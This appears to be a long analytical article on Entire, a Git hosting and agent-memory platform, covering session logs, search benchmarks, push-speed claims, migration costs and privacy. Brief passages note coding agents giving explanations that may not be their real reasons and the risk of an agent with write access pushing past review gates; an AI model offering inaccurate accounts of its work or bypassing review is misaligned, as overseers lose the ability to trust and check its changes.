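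Knowing what to trust in a stored session is the harder problem, because an accurate log can still contain an agent's mistakes. Early in a session, an agent might write that nothing uses a certain function, then discover forty steps later that the billing system does. A later agent that retrieves only the first passage will delete the function with more confidence than if it had found nothing.

Turning logs into notes doesn't remove such errors. In *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, Dolezal (2026) checked notes that his company, Dosu, had saved from agent sessions. Dosu sells shared memory for agents, so it had an interest in a good result. The notes did connect failures to their fixes, but some gave incorrect file paths, and one made a claim that its cited source didn't support.

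An agent's explanation may not be the real reason for what it did. A model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model produced the code. Suppose an agent reads a settings file in which another service has a limit of 100, writes 100 into the new code, and then explains that this is a common choice for public APIs. It may have copied the number from the file. The tool calls are better evidence here because they show what the agent read, ran and changed, which also makes them a better place to start when investigating a failure. Entire promises access to the reasoning behind a change, but it doesn't seem to have tested how often the stated reasoning is the real one.

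Some reasons are never recorded in a session. If a manager agreed on the limit with a customer by phone and told the developer to use 100, the log contains the number but doesn't mention the call.

Danjou believes that an agent's context matters as much as its code, but he doubts that anyone will read all these transcripts if agents become fully autonomous, because an agent doesn't need to remember reasoning it can work out again. That seems right for reasons that are visible in the code, such as a check that prevents a division by zero. It doesn't work for the nightly import, because the evidence was in request logs that the company may have since deleted. Repeating a failed experiment also takes more work than reading about it. Danjou accepts that autonomy could just as well make the records more necessary, because no person was there to remember anything.

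Session logs can be worth keeping even if they aren't more important than code. Scarlett gives a practical reason to keep them when she writes that "the agent wrote it that way" isn't a root cause when production is down. A team will probably never open most of its stored sessions, but it can't know in advance which ones it will need. Keeping them is sensible as long as the team has thought about who can read them and treats them as evidence to check.

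### Continuous Memory

Scarlett describes a person reading a past session to investigate one commit. Entire wants agents to use Continuous Memory to consult old sessions routinely, before they change anything. Continuous Memory consists of two open-source additions to the command-line program. According to Cornelißen, `entire-graph` maps the structure of the code, and `entire-brain` attaches past sessions to that map.

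`entire-graph` reads the source files and builds a map of which functions and classes exist, where each one is and which others use it. It runs on the developer's machine without an AI model, and the same commit always produces the same map. The README for version 0.2.0, released in July, lists 36 programming languages that the program can analyse in depth (Entire, 2026). For example, an agent about to change a login function can learn from the map that 14 other pieces of code depend on it. Entire warns that such counts are estimates, because the program doesn't analyse code as thoroughly as a compiler would.

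The map doesn't show why the login function works as it does. With `entire-brain`, an agent can use the map to find what depends on the function, then read the attached sessions in which other agents changed it to learn why. A team can also store this memory centrally with Entire so that all its agents share it.

The map tracks a function across sessions using an ID built from its repository, language, file path, type and name. Editing the function doesn't change the ID, but renaming it or moving it to another file does. `entire-graph` then matches the old function to the new one by similarity, which can fail. A large reorganisation of the code could therefore disconnect some functions from their history, just when a developer is most likely to wonder how things used to work.

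In one test Entire reports, answering five questions about a central part of the database program Redis took about 2,300 tokens with the map and about 654,000 tokens by reading all 23 files that mention that part. Entire presents this as a 283-fold reduction. But without the map, an agent would normally search for the part's name and read the lines around each match, rather than read every file in full. Entire also notes that the reduction is less than tenfold for code that few other files use. And the saving on one question can be a small part of a whole task, because the agent also has to write the change, run the tests and fix what fails.

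On its October home page, Entire claimed that the map cuts token spending by "up to 71%", without describing how it measured this. It also advertised a score of 94.74 percent on LoCoMo, which tests how well AI systems remember long everyday conversations. That is a good score, but the test doesn't involve code.

### Searching code and sessions

Agentic Search, which Entire released in September, provides much of the same functionality from Entire's servers. It combines two kinds of search, and the agent chooses between them for each query.

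Code search finds exact text and the places that define or use a function. Semantic search covers sessions and commit messages, matching by meaning as well as by exact words. After a push, Entire splits the new session logs and commit messages into short passages and stores them in a search database in the customer's region. An agent that searches for "rate limit retry logic" can then find the session in which another agent wrote that logic, even if the word "retry" never appears in the code. The result includes the code, the commit and the session.

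Drenova tested the feature on nine questions about Entire's own engineering history, such as why a rate limiter counts inputs when one would expect it to count requests. Two identical Claude agents answered each question ten times. Both had the full Git history and could read pull requests and issues on GitHub, but only one had Agentic Search. Lagonsin (2026), in *Entire launches Agentic Search for code repositories*, gives the detailed results. (The article wrongly names Nat Friedman as Entire's founder, but its totals match Drenova's.)

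| | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, all nine questions | 70 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Average tokens per question | 547,000 | 262,000 |
| Average cost per question | $0.38 | $0.23 |
| Average steps | 14 | 7 |
| Correct answers, hardest question | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time, hardest question | 407 seconds | 35 seconds |

Almost the entire gain in accuracy came from the hardest question, which was about the design history of an autoscaler, a program that adds and removes servers as demand changes. On the other eight questions, the agent without search was right in 70 of 80 runs and the agent with search in 71. The benchmark therefore shows that the agent needed search to answer one question, but not that search makes answers more accurate in general. An agent could find most of the other answers by reading through the Git history.

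The efficiency gain looks more reliable, since average tokens and steps both fell by about half. Part of the drop may also come from the autoscaler question, which the agent without search answered incorrectly after nearly seven minutes.

Drenova admits that questions from Entire's own history may favour Entire's product. She also points out that agents write detailed messages for most of the company's commits, which helps the agent without search. A team with one-word commit messages might see a larger difference. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the stored sessions from the effect of a good index, because the second agent got both. A third agent with the raw transcripts and ordinary text search would have shown how much each contributes. Entire has published the test so that others can run it on their own repositories, and a team could add that third agent.

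Drenova's earlier study is a reason for caution about savings on everyday work. It compared code search tools, without stored sessions, on 60 tasks from Entire's own project. One tool cut the median search time from 14.7 to 1.7 milliseconds, but the average run only went from 38.6 to 37 seconds because the agent spent nearly all its time waiting for the model. Entire then built a tool that puts the most relevant results first. With it, agents searched 9.5 percent less and cost 8.2 percent less, but made slightly more tool calls in total. Results varied so much between tasks that Drenova concluded the data don't support a general claim that better search means fewer calls and lower costs.

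### What others have found

No outside researcher seems to have tested whether Entire's memory saves tokens or prevents bugs. The nearest evidence concerns parts of the idea.

Agents often relearn the same facts about a repository. Dolezal had Claude Code and Codex work through tasks from the AI SDK, a public project by the web company Vercel, and extracted 242 facts about the repository from 107 sessions. The agents worked out 68 of these facts from scratch in more than one task. They learned one rule, that certain packages need building before their tests will run, in 59 sessions across 40 tasks. This repetition indicates how much work a memory could save at most, but Dolezal didn't measure how much time or money the agents would have saved with one.

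*Agent Retrieval Bench* uses 427 examples from 25 repositories to test whether agents can find the right files before they write any code. Agents missed every relevant file in 27 to 35 percent of the examples. In a small experiment, agents that started with files from a search tool chose better files and explored less than agents that started with random ones. This supports giving agents a better starting point, but random files are a weak baseline, and the benchmark covers repository files, not old sessions.

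Agents also have to use the memory they are given. In Entire's benchmark, the agent used search in all 90 runs without being told to, and used it first in 66. By contrast, CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) reports that in early experiments, agents with both a search index and a local copy of the code skipped the index whenever the bug report named specific files, so the tester had to order them to use it. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since an agent asked why something happened looks for history, while one given a file name goes straight to the file. Bug reports that name files are very common in daily work, and an agent that goes straight to the file may never see the session in which another agent tried the same fix and had to undo it.

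Agents don't always need more memory. The build rule that Dolezal's agents kept rediscovering was already in the project's `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for coding agents, which Codex had loaded in every run. The file contained the instruction to build first but no explanation that skipping this step causes a confusing error about a missing package. Either old sessions or one more sentence in the file could supply that explanation.

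## How the hosting network works and how fast it is

Entire keeps code and agent sessions on servers that it advertises as "the fastest Git network on Earth". When the network opened in July 2026, it held only copies of GitHub repositories, placed closer to the agents that read them. Since October, it has also been able to hold the originals.

### Mirrors of GitHub repositories

To create a mirror, a developer gives Entire's app access to a repository on GitHub and chooses one or more regions. Entire then copies the repository to a cluster (a group of servers that work together) in each region. An agent running in Frankfurt can clone from the Frankfurt copy instead of sending the request to GitHub's servers. The original stays on GitHub, where colleagues can keep using it without changing anything.

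Mirrors speed up reading but not writing. Entire's *Mirrors in CLI* explains that Entire forwards a push to GitHub, which checks the developer's permissions and applies the project's branch protection as usual. The push can't finish until GitHub accepts it, and it fails during a GitHub outage.

Developers can avoid this for work in progress by starting a branch's name with `entire/unmirrored/`. Entire keeps such a branch in the region where it arrived and doesn't forward it, so agents can push to it while GitHub is down, and GitHub's push rate limits don't apply. When the work is ready, the developer pushes it again under an ordinary name. But Entire doesn't back up these branches or copy them to other regions, so a team that uses them during an outage has its newest work only on one cluster and the machines that produced it.

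Entire copies the list of people with access from GitHub once an hour. Someone who loses access on GitHub may still be able to read the mirror until the next update, according to Entire's *Troubleshooting*. GitHub will reject that person's ordinary pushes immediately, but Entire uses the hourly list for unmirrored branches, so they could presumably still write to those for up to an hour. Mirrors don't support Git LFS, an add-on that stores large files such as videos outside the repository, so a project that uses it has to fetch those files from GitHub.

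### Repositories hosted by Entire

A repository that starts on Entire has a primary cluster, and its owner can add copies in other regions. In the example on Entire's home page, the primary is in Ohio, with copies in Sydney, Frankfurt and Mumbai. Some companies will choose regions for legal reasons, but the choice also affects speed, because a request from Frankfurt to Ohio has to cross the Atlantic and the response has to come back.

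*Introducing Distributed Git Hosting* (Dohmke, 2026) describes a network with two layers. A global control plane tracks who each user is, what they may access and where each repository is. Regional data planes store the repositories.

Dohmke contrasts this with platforms that keep the world's software in a single location. A single location can still have several servers. GitHub's *Introducing DGit* (2016) describes a system that kept three copies of every repository, each on a different server, so people could still read a repository when two of those servers were down. Entire differs in that a customer can put copies on several continents and have agents read from the nearest.

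According to Entire's documentation, developers choose from a short list of regional clusters, which they share with other customers. This contradicts Kelly's claim in IT Pro that Entire's design gives every developer a dedicated server. Kelly's claim may be a garbled account of how Git works, since every clone is a complete repository and a developer's own machine could in principle serve it to others. Entire has promised to let customers run its software themselves, which would allow a company to have a dedicated server, but it has not yet done so.

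### How an agent reads a repository

Suppose a repository has its primary in Ohio and a copy in Frankfurt, and an agent in Frankfurt needs a clone. The agent runs Entire's clone command with the repository's name, and Entire looks up which clusters hold it. In an interactive terminal, the command prompts the user to choose a cluster. Agents usually run commands without an interactive terminal, and according to Entire, the command then clones from the primary, in Ohio.

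This agent would therefore clone from Ohio even though there is a copy in its own city. To avoid that, its instructions have to name the Frankfurt cluster or include the option `--nearest`, which times the connection to each cluster and picks the fastest. For mirrors of GitHub repositories, the default is the Ohio cluster, and the command fails if the mirror has no copy there. A team could easily set up four regions and still have all its agents read from one.

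Once the command has a cluster, it starts an ordinary `git clone`. Git has no built-in support for addresses that begin with `entire://`, so it calls a helper program that Entire installs with its CLI. The helper handles the login and the connection, and the cluster sends the files and their history. The address in the finished clone includes the cluster's name, so later reads and pushes also go to that cluster.

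### How an agent pushes, and what happens when two push at once

Git names every stored file and commit with a code it calculates from the contents. Two servers therefore won't hold different versions under the same name, so a host can spread most of a push across many machines without conflicts. Entire writes the new files and commits to several storage nodes in more than one availability zone (a data centre, or a group of them, with its own power and network).

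Conflicts can only arise over the branch, which is a small pointer to the latest commit. Entire protects it with a rule called compare-and-set. Each push specifies the pointer's expected current commit and the new commit, and the server moves the pointer only if it is still at the expected one.

For example, suppose `main` points to commit A, and two agents have each built a new commit on top of A. The first agent asks to move `main` from A to B, and the server accepts. The second then asks to move it from A to C. The server rejects this request because `main` now points to B. If it had accepted, C would have replaced B, and `main` would have lost the first agent's work. The second agent has to fetch B, combine it with its own work and push again.

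Other Git hosts treat conflicting pushes in much the same way. When many agents push to one branch, most pushes fail and the agents have to retry. According to *30 vs 300*, a test by Diversion, which sells a replacement for Git, no amount of server hardware would remove these retries. The usual solution is to give each agent its own branch and merge the branches later, which moves the wait from the push to the merge.

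Owners can also forbid direct pushes to a branch. At Entire's strictest level of protection, the branch changes only when Entire itself merges into it, for instance at the end of a trail. A team that relies on the gates in Trails should use this level, because otherwise an agent with write access could push straight to `main`. For a GitHub mirror, the team has to set the branch protection rules on GitHub.

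### When regions disagree or fail

Entire doesn't seem to have published how far a copy can lag behind the primary, or whether a push completes only after the copies in other regions are updated. So if an agent pushes to Ohio and a review agent reads from Frankfurt a second later, the review agent might get either the new commit or the old one.

A CI job that requests a specific commit will fail visibly if the copy doesn't have it yet, but a job that requests the latest version of a branch could test old code and report that everything passed.

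GitHub's *Git's database internals IV* (2022) treats Git as a distributed database, in which each copy can work alone and catches up through fetches and pushes. Git users are used to their clones being out of date as soon as somebody else pushes. But they expect the server to have the current version, and when a repository is on four clusters, they need to know which cluster has it.

It is also unclear what happens when an agent pushes to a copy of an Entire repository. The word "primary" suggests that every push ends up at that cluster, because two regions that accepted pushes to the same branch independently could accept conflicting changes. If so, an agent in Sydney would read from a nearby server but wait for the cluster in Ohio each time it pushed. That would weaken Dohmke's promise that agents can push "close to where they operate".

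Entire has said more about failures inside a region. When a storage node falls behind, it fetches only the data it is missing from the other nodes. In one test, this reduced the repair from 92 objects to 6, according to Entire's list of July updates (2026). The repair process also keeps the copies spread across availability zones, so the loss of one data centre shouldn't take a repository offline.

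Entire says that if a whole region fails, the customer's other regions "keep serving". This is plausible for reads, though a clone that points to the failed cluster would need a new address. Pushes are harder because another cluster has to take over if the primary fails. Unless that cluster already has every commit the primary had accepted, some work will be lost. Entire's guides to hosting and to the repository commands don't describe such a takeover.

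All the regions depend on the control plane for identity and access, and it could also fail, much as GitHub's logins did on 17 August. Entire signs people in through regional servers, and since July its CLI has reused a regional login for later Git commands. Both might let some work continue if the control plane fails, but it would take a real outage to confirm that.

### The server software is still closed

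In July, Dohmke promised that Entire would open-source the network "in the coming months" and let others run their own nodes. Later that month, Open Source For You's *Entire To Open Source Git Backend, Expands AI-Native Platform Into India* still described this as a plan. There is no sign that Entire has published the code since. Before the October launch, a label on Entire's website still read "decentralized everywhere: SOON".

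Only parts of Entire are open source, though The Stack called it an "open source platform" in July. The command-line program and several tools are open source. Entire's list of updates puts the server software, EntireDB, in a separate section from its open-source projects.

Outsiders can't check how EntireDB handles a lost primary or a lagging copy until the code is public, though a delay of a few months is not unusual for a young company.

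### What the speed tests send

Entire has released forgemark, the program it used to measure its advertised push speeds. It simulates a group of agents pushing to a Git host at the same time and measures how many pushes the host completes and how long they take. Users can vary the number of agents, the size of the repository, the kind of branch and the pattern of work.

For its July announcement, Entire published three results from its own network:

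| Test | Simulated clients | What each client did | Duration | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone | 200, in Frankfurt (40%), Paris, London and Dublin | Made shallow clones, which leave out most of the history | About 3 minutes | About 570,000 clones an hour |
| Push | 128 | Pushed 1 to 10 files of 2 KB each to its own branch | 2 minutes | 586 pushes a second |
| Mixed | 128 | Made a shallow clone, pushed five times and started again | Not given | About 470 operations a second |

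Each test used a single repository. The hourly figure for clones is extrapolated from a three-minute test, which at that rate comes to about 28,500 clones. The test doesn't show whether the network could sustain that rate for an hour.

Entire reports 586 pushes a second "to a single repository or branch", but the test supports that figure only for a repository. Each of the 128 agents pushed to its own branch, so each branch received about 4.6 pushes a second and no two agents competed to update the same one. If they had all pushed to `main`, most of the pushes would have needed retries.

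The mixed test comes closest to how agents work. Entire gives a median response time of 50 to 60 milliseconds for it, but if 128 agents complete 470 operations a second, each agent completes one every 0.27 seconds on average, about five times the median. The agents may have spent the rest of the time preparing their next commits, or a minority of operations may have been very slow. A team with many agents would want to know which, because one slow push can hold up everything that depends on it.

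### Where the 89 times comes from

Entire's home page compares five hosts, all measured with forgemark. The last two columns below are calculations from its figures.

| Host | Pushes per second | Pushes per hour | Entire's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entire | 418 | 1,504,800 | |
| Cursor | 65 | 234,000 | 6.4 times |
| Pierre | 15 | 54,000 | 27.9 times |
| GitLab | 10 | 36,000 | 41.8 times |
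| GitHub | 4.7 | 16,920 | 88.9 times |

The advertised "up to 89×" is 418 divided by 4.7, and the "six times faster than Cursor's Origin" that Kelly reported is 418 divided by 65. Entire doesn't give the settings for this test next to the chart. Its result of 418 is lower than its 586 in July, so something must have changed, perhaps the number of agents or the size of the repository.

The comparison with Cursor has changed much more. In July, Entire claimed to be up to 25 times faster. Mitchell (2026), in *Entire launches distributed Git network for AI agents*, explains that Entire calculated this by dividing its own result by Cursor's public claim of 81,000 pushes an hour. When Entire measured Cursor with forgemark, it recorded the equivalent of 234,000 an hour, nearly three times the public figure. Entire deserves credit for publishing the less flattering number. But it had attributed the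 25-times claim to its "initial testing", and a reader would have assumed that it had tested both services.

### What GitHub's 4.7 measures

The figure of 4.7 pushes a second can't be GitHub's total capacity, because GitHub's servers handled about 177,000 Git operations a second in August. Most of those were probably reads, but the figure can still only be the rate GitHub allowed one tester, most likely in one repository.

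It probably isn't the speed a single developer experiences either. If this test also used 128 agents, and each waited for one push to finish before starting the next, 4.7 pushes a second would mean the average push took 27 seconds on GitHub, compared with 0.3 seconds on Entire. A small push to GitHub normally takes a few seconds at most, so GitHub more likely made the agents queue or rejected some of their pushes.

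Entire acknowledges that GitHub limits how often people can push, and offers unmirrored branches as a way to avoid the limit. A host can set such limits far below what its machines could handle. If forgemark ran into one on GitHub, the chart compares GitHub's policy with Entire's capacity. A queued agent is delayed whatever the reason, and a team that hits GitHub's limit would benefit from moving. But Entire may have to introduce its own limits once it has many customers with hundreds of agents each.

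Entire also had very little traffic. It published the five figures on its website before registration opened to everyone in October, so they date from the preview, when Entire was admitting people gradually from a waitlist to monitor the load. GitHub was handling its usual traffic during its test. A fairer comparison would repeat the test now, and again in a year if Entire grows.

### Who would notice the difference

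Teams that mirror a GitHub repository don't get the 89-fold advantage on ordinary pushes, because those still go through GitHub. In a July update, Entire (2026) noted that its push test used a repository hosted on Entire, and that mirrors speed up cloning and pulling. According to Dohmke, the July results came from the direct path that unmirrored branches use, which skips synchronisation with GitHub. On a mirrored repository, pushes are therefore fastest to branches that Entire doesn't back up.

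The claimed advantage is much smaller for reads, which make up most of the traffic from agents. Open Source For You reported Entire's claim that it clones repositories more than three times faster than GitHub. That speedup, which also applies to mirrors, could still matter to a team whose agents clone a large repository all day.

Few teams push often enough to need 418 pushes a second. Rickard's *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour* describes one of the busiest known examples, the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in the language Rust. The project averaged 695 commits an hour for two weeks. Even with a separate push for every commit, that is one push every five seconds, and GitHub's result in Entire's test is 24 times higher. Pushes can come in bursts above the average, and agents that save their work after every step could push far more often than they make lasting commits. Still,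 a team would need a very large group of agents in one repository before GitHub's rate became the main thing slowing it down.

Rickard expects such groups to become common, with agents trying many versions of a change and throwing most of them away. He is building a competing Git server, which accepted 4.79 million pushes an hour in his own test, about three times the figure on Entire's home page. The set-ups differ, so this doesn't prove that his server is faster, but it makes the claim of "the fastest Git network on Earth" hard to defend without testing both under the same conditions.

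The Next Web's *Entire launches a distributed Git network built for AI coding agents* pointed out in July that the figures were Entire's own and that nobody had independently verified them. No outsider seems to have published a forgemark run since then, although the program is free and Entire soon updated it to run on more kinds of machines. Someone could learn more than the home page offers by running it twice on each host, once with a handful of agents and once with hundreds. If GitHub kept up in the small run and stalled in the large one, most teams would have little reason to move for faster pushes.

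## Moving a project to Entire: tests, costs and data

Few teams need Entire's push speed, so a team considering leaving GitHub is more likely to want Trails or the stored sessions. Suppose our invented company with the public API is considering moving the API's repository to Entire. The steps and limits below apply to any team making this move.

### A trial on a mirror

The simplest way to start is to leave the repository on GitHub and mirror it on Entire. Entire says its GitHub app gets access to the repository and permission to read the organisation's members and teams. The trial is easy to undo, and Entire's *Mirror a GitHub Repository* explains how to point a clone back at GitHub.

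Trails work on mirrors, so the company can find out how useful the review agents are before it moves anything. Cornelißen suggests testing with a repository that isn't critical, so an internal tool would be a better first choice than the API.

During the trial, the original is still on GitHub, which runs the tests and keeps the issues. The hardest parts of a move come when the company leaves GitHub and has to replace its test runner and issue tracker, and the trial doesn't cover them.

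### Converting the tests

The company's tests run on GitHub Actions. Files in the `.github/workflows/` folder specify what starts each workflow, what kind of machine it needs and which commands to run. On Entire, the company has to choose between Depot and Buildkite. Cornelißen says both provide a command that is supposed to take over existing GitHub workflows.

Depot's CI engine uses the same workflow language as GitHub Actions, so much of the conversion is copying. Galbraith (2026), in *Depot CI is now available in Entire*, describes the steps:

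1. Someone who owns the company's Depot organisation, and who may install plugins on Entire, connects the two.
2. In a clone that points to Entire, a developer runs `depot ci migrate --forge=entire`. The command copies the workflows into `.depot/workflows/` and makes changes for compatibility.
3. The developer adds the passwords and keys that the workflows use. Depot can import them from GitHub, but only when the developer works in a clone that still pushes to GitHub.
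4. The developer commits the new files and pushes them to Entire, which starts the first run.

After that, each push to a branch starts the matching workflows, and the results appear next to the commit in Entire. Pushing a tag (a permanent name for one commit, often used to mark a release) starts them too, but those results appear only in Depot. If the company publishes releases this way and watches only Entire, it could miss a failed release.

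At launch, activity on a trail couldn't start a workflow. Galbraith wrote that triggers for trails were "coming soon" and advised developers to use pushes. This can affect what the tests catch, because a GitHub workflow started by a pull request normally tests the branch as it would look after the merge, while one started by a push tests the branch alone.

For example, one agent renames the function that looks up a customer's account, and another agent adds the rate limit and calls the function by its old name. Both branches pass their tests. After the first branch merges, the second agent pushes a small fix. On GitHub, the pull request's tests would fail because the old name is gone. On Entire, the converted workflow would pass again, and the program would break after the second merge. The company can avoid this by adding a step that merges the latest version of main into the branch before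 testing, but somebody has to know that the converted workflow needs it.

Some workflows may not convert at all. *Depot CI*, a guide from elizaOS, an open-source project for building AI agents, lists the workflows that the project left on GitHub in May. Depot replaced every request for a Mac or Windows machine with a request for Ubuntu Linux, which lacks the tools to build iPhone apps or Windows installers. The project also kept its publishing workflows on GitHub because it wanted their credentials to work predictably. Depot may have fixed some of this since. The API runs on Linux, so the company would probably have little trouble, but a team that makes a phone app should check before it moves.

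Depot recommends running the old workflows alongside the new ones during a migration. Depot says the old ones stay in the repository and keep running on GitHub until the team switches over. But GitHub only runs them on code it receives, so a company that has already moved its original repository to Entire would need to push to both hosts for a while to compare the results.

Galbraith promises CI "without any need for GitHub", which would have helped during the August failures of GitHub Actions. But many workflows use steps that other people publish on GitHub, such as one that installs a programming language. Depot's command copies the steps in the company's own repository, and Galbraith doesn't mention copying anyone else's. Unless Depot keeps its own copies of those, a GitHub outage could still stop a test run.

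### What has no equivalent on Entire

Kelly's claim that Entire has GitHub's basic features is fair for storing, reviewing and merging code. But in early November, Entire's home page didn't list an issue tracker or a package registry among its features.

GitHub users report bugs and plan work in issues. The company could turn an issue it is about to work on into the goal of a trail. This works less well for a bug that nobody plans to fix this year, because the trail would stay open with no code on it. Companies that already track work in a separate program such as Jira won't miss GitHub's issues. Others can keep using them, but their developers will then need both sites.

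A package registry distributes finished software, such as the library that the company's customers use to call its API. If the library is on npm, which GitHub also owns, the move doesn't affect it. Private packages on GitHub's own registry would have to stay there or move to another registry, and the company would have to update every build that downloads them.

Old pull requests are another problem, because a Git push doesn't copy them. GitLab's *Migrate from GitHub* describes an importer that copies pull requests and their comments, though it puts comments from before 2017 in separate threads. The hosting guide that Entire published just before the launch covers new repositories and mirrors but doesn't mention such an importer. The company should therefore keep its old GitHub repository, at least as a read-only archive. It could also tailor its review agents during the trial, because the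 command for this uses recent pull requests and issues, which a new repository on Entire doesn't have.

Maganti finds that GitHub's alternatives lack its shared community. This matters most to open-source projects, and a forge that is a few weeks old can't have built a community on GitHub's scale. The company loses little by moving a private API, because strangers don't contribute to it. If its customer library is open source, moving it could discourage contributions, since a customer who wants to fix a small bug probably already has a GitHub account. The company could move the server code and leave the library on GitHub with a mirror on Entire, and one trail could presumably still cover both.

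### What the review agents cost

During the preview, the company pays Entire only for the tokens that the review agents' models use, not for the cloud machines that run the preconfigured agents. Cornelißen, citing Entire's billing documentation, reports that customers prepay for tokens by buying credit. Each new account gets a one-time $100 credit, which requires no card number and expires after 90 days.

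Because the review agents run on every push, the cost is roughly:

**pushes × review agents × cost per review**

Reviews have no fixed price, since a long change uses more tokens than a short one. If the company has three review agents and each review costs 40 cents, each push costs $1.20 and the $100 runs out after 83 pushes. The 40 cents is an assumption, but it is believable for a small change because Drenova's test agents cost 23 to 38 cents per question about Entire's code. A review of 1,230 new lines could cost much more.

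| Pushes per day | Cost per day | How long $100 lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1.20 | 83 days |
| 10 | $12 | About 8 days |
| 50 | $60 | Less than 2 days |
| 200 | $240 | Less than half a day |

With these numbers, a team that pushes at least once a day would use up its credit by the end of the 90 days, so the credit would only cover a short trial.

The number of pushes is hard to predict when agents make them. If a coding agent needs six pushes before the scores are good enough, one change costs $7.20. Ten developers who each finish five such changes a week would spend $360 a week, or about $1,560 a month. That may still be cheap compared with the hours they would spend reading. But much of this spending depends on how often the agent pushes, because each push starts another set of paid reviews. Cornelißen advises teams to keep count of pushes during the first weeks.

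The company can reduce the cost without removing any reviewers if its agents push less often. According to Galbraith, Depot lets an agent run tests and read the results without pushing. An agent could therefore push only once its tests pass, so that the company doesn't pay three reviewers to read code that doesn't work. But unpushed work exists only on the machine where the agent is running.

This calculation excludes the coding agents' own tokens and the company's bill from Depot or Buildkite. Entire may also charge for hosting after the preview, so the company can't yet work out what staying would cost.

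### Who can read the prompts

By default, everyone who can read the repository can also read the prompts and the agents' replies, which in a public repository means everyone on the internet. Developers don't always write prompts with other readers in mind. One might tell an agent, "Raise the limit, our biggest customer is threatening to leave," which the company wouldn't want a contractor or a competitor to read.

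Entire's program removes some sensitive text before it saves a session. *Privacy and Redaction* lists what the program looks for by default, mainly passwords and keys in recognisable forms. Entire calls this redaction "a safety net rather than a guarantee" and recommends private repositories for customer data and regulated material. The table shows how the default settings treat some examples of what could easily appear in a session.

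| In the session | What happens by default |
| --- | --- |
| An access key for a cloud service | Entire usually removes it |
| A database address that contains a password | Entire usually removes it |
| A short password in a prompt | It may well stay, because it looks like an ordinary word |
| A customer's email address | It stays, because the filter for personal data is off |
| A screenshot of a customer's account | It stays, because Entire never scans images |

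The transcript can also expose passwords that aren't in the repository. Developers usually keep passwords in a settings file that Git ignores, so the file never reaches the server. If an agent opens that file while looking for a bug, the contents can end up in the transcript, and Entire can remove only the passwords it recognises. Telling the agent not to open such files is safer than relying on Entire to remove the passwords.

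The company can turn on the filter for email addresses, phone numbers and similar data. A stronger option is the OpenAI Privacy Filter, an AI model that runs on the developer's own machine before a push and finds names and other details that fixed patterns miss. But it works only with Entire's older session storage, which the company would have to switch back to. By default, a new repository's sessions go to the server without this check. A new customer could turn on the Privacy Filter, see no error and wrongly assume that it had removed the names.

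In September, Entire wrote that it ran no service that received transcripts, because they went only to whichever Git server the team used. That assurance doesn't cover a team that hosts its repository on Entire, because Entire now runs the Git server. The team can keep sessions on its developers' machines, but then its agents can't look up one another's past work, so a separate repository with fewer readers may suit it better. It should decide before the first push, because deleting a session from the server doesn't delete copies that people have already fetched.

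### Which other companies get the code

The review agents run in sandboxes, which are cloud machines supplied by Daytona and E2B. Using Trails therefore means sharing code with at least one company besides Entire. Since the agents are Claude Code and Codex, the code presumably also goes to models from Anthropic or OpenAI. A team that already writes its code with these agents has accepted sharing it with Anthropic or OpenAI, but may not have heard of Daytona or E2B.

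Depot or Buildkite needs the code too, along with any passwords the tests use. Entire's command-line program sends usage statistics to PostHog, an analytics company, unless the developer opts out. The statistics include command names but no prompts or code. Entire also uses Datadog for monitoring, according to its privacy policy.

In the EU, a company needs a contract governing how a supplier may process personal data on its behalf. In late October, Cornelißen found no standard contract of this kind linked on Entire's site, only an address for requests. He would ask for the contract and details of what the sandbox companies receive before using Trails on code connected with customers. That is good advice, particularly because the privacy policy he found was from 6 July, before Entire opened Trails to the public.

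### Where the code is stored and which law applies

Customers can store repositories in the US, the EU, Australia, India and, since 28 October, the UK. Entire advertises "sovereign code hosting" in the jurisdictions they choose. This choice determines where the repository is stored, but not necessarily where a sandbox runs while it reviews the code. In its privacy policy, Entire says only that it will process data from the European Economic Area within that area where possible. It relies on standard contractual clauses for transfers elsewhere.

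A British customer with code on a British server still has a contract with Entire Inc, a company registered in Delaware. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, American authorities with a valid order can make an American provider hand over data it controls, even when the data is stored abroad. British and European data protection law still applies to the customer, so both sets of rules can cover the same repository. "Sovereign" is too strong a word for what Entire sells. Most teams that leave GitHub already face this risk, because GitHub is American too.

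Using a European host doesn't remove every dependence on the US either. heise online's *GitHub-Alternative gesperrt* (2026) reports that Codeberg, run by a German non-profit, lost its domain name in November and was unreachable for hours, apparently because of an email from the United States. Developers with a recent clone still had their code but couldn't reach the shared copy.

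## What GitHub, Cursor and others have built instead

Several other companies were also rebuilding source control for coding agents when Entire launched. *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists four posts on the subject from a single fortnight in October, by Anthropic, GitHub, Entire and the makers of Enroute, a new Git server. OpenAI published another on 2 November, and Cursor had opened its own host that summer. Nearly all of this work went into servers. Of these companies, only Anthropic seems to have changed code review as much as Entire has.

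### GitHub's new storage

GitHub's current storage system, Spokes, locks a whole repository each time somebody pushes to it. While GitHub moves to Azure, most repositories have two of their five copies there, and each push has to hold the lock for the 25 milliseconds it takes messages to travel between regions and back. This limits a repository to 40 pushes a second, even if each one goes to a different branch.

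This lock has kept GitHub's busiest repositories from moving to Azure. White and Dye say 99.99999 percent of repositories have a copy there. To move the rest, GitHub is changing Spokes so that a push locks only the branch it updates. In GitHub's internal tests, this allowed three to four times as many writes.

The bigger change is Rubicon, a storage design that Raman and Celenza (2026), in *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture*, present as a way for thousands of agents to push to one repository at once. Like Entire's servers, it handles two parts of a push separately: the packfile, which is a compressed bundle of the new files and commits, and the request to move the branch. Nesbitt summarises how the system deals with them:

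1. A temporary server receives the push, indexes the packfile and uploads it to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's cloud service for storing files.
2. The server asks a separate service, Ref-CAS, to move the branch.
3. Ref-CAS applies the same compare-and-set rule as Entire, and moves the branch once enough of the service's own copies agree.

A push then waits only for other pushes to the same branch. The temporary servers keep recent data on disk to answer reads quickly, but GitHub can replace everything on them. GitHub should therefore be able to add servers for a busy repository without slowing pushes, which it can't do with full copies in Spokes.

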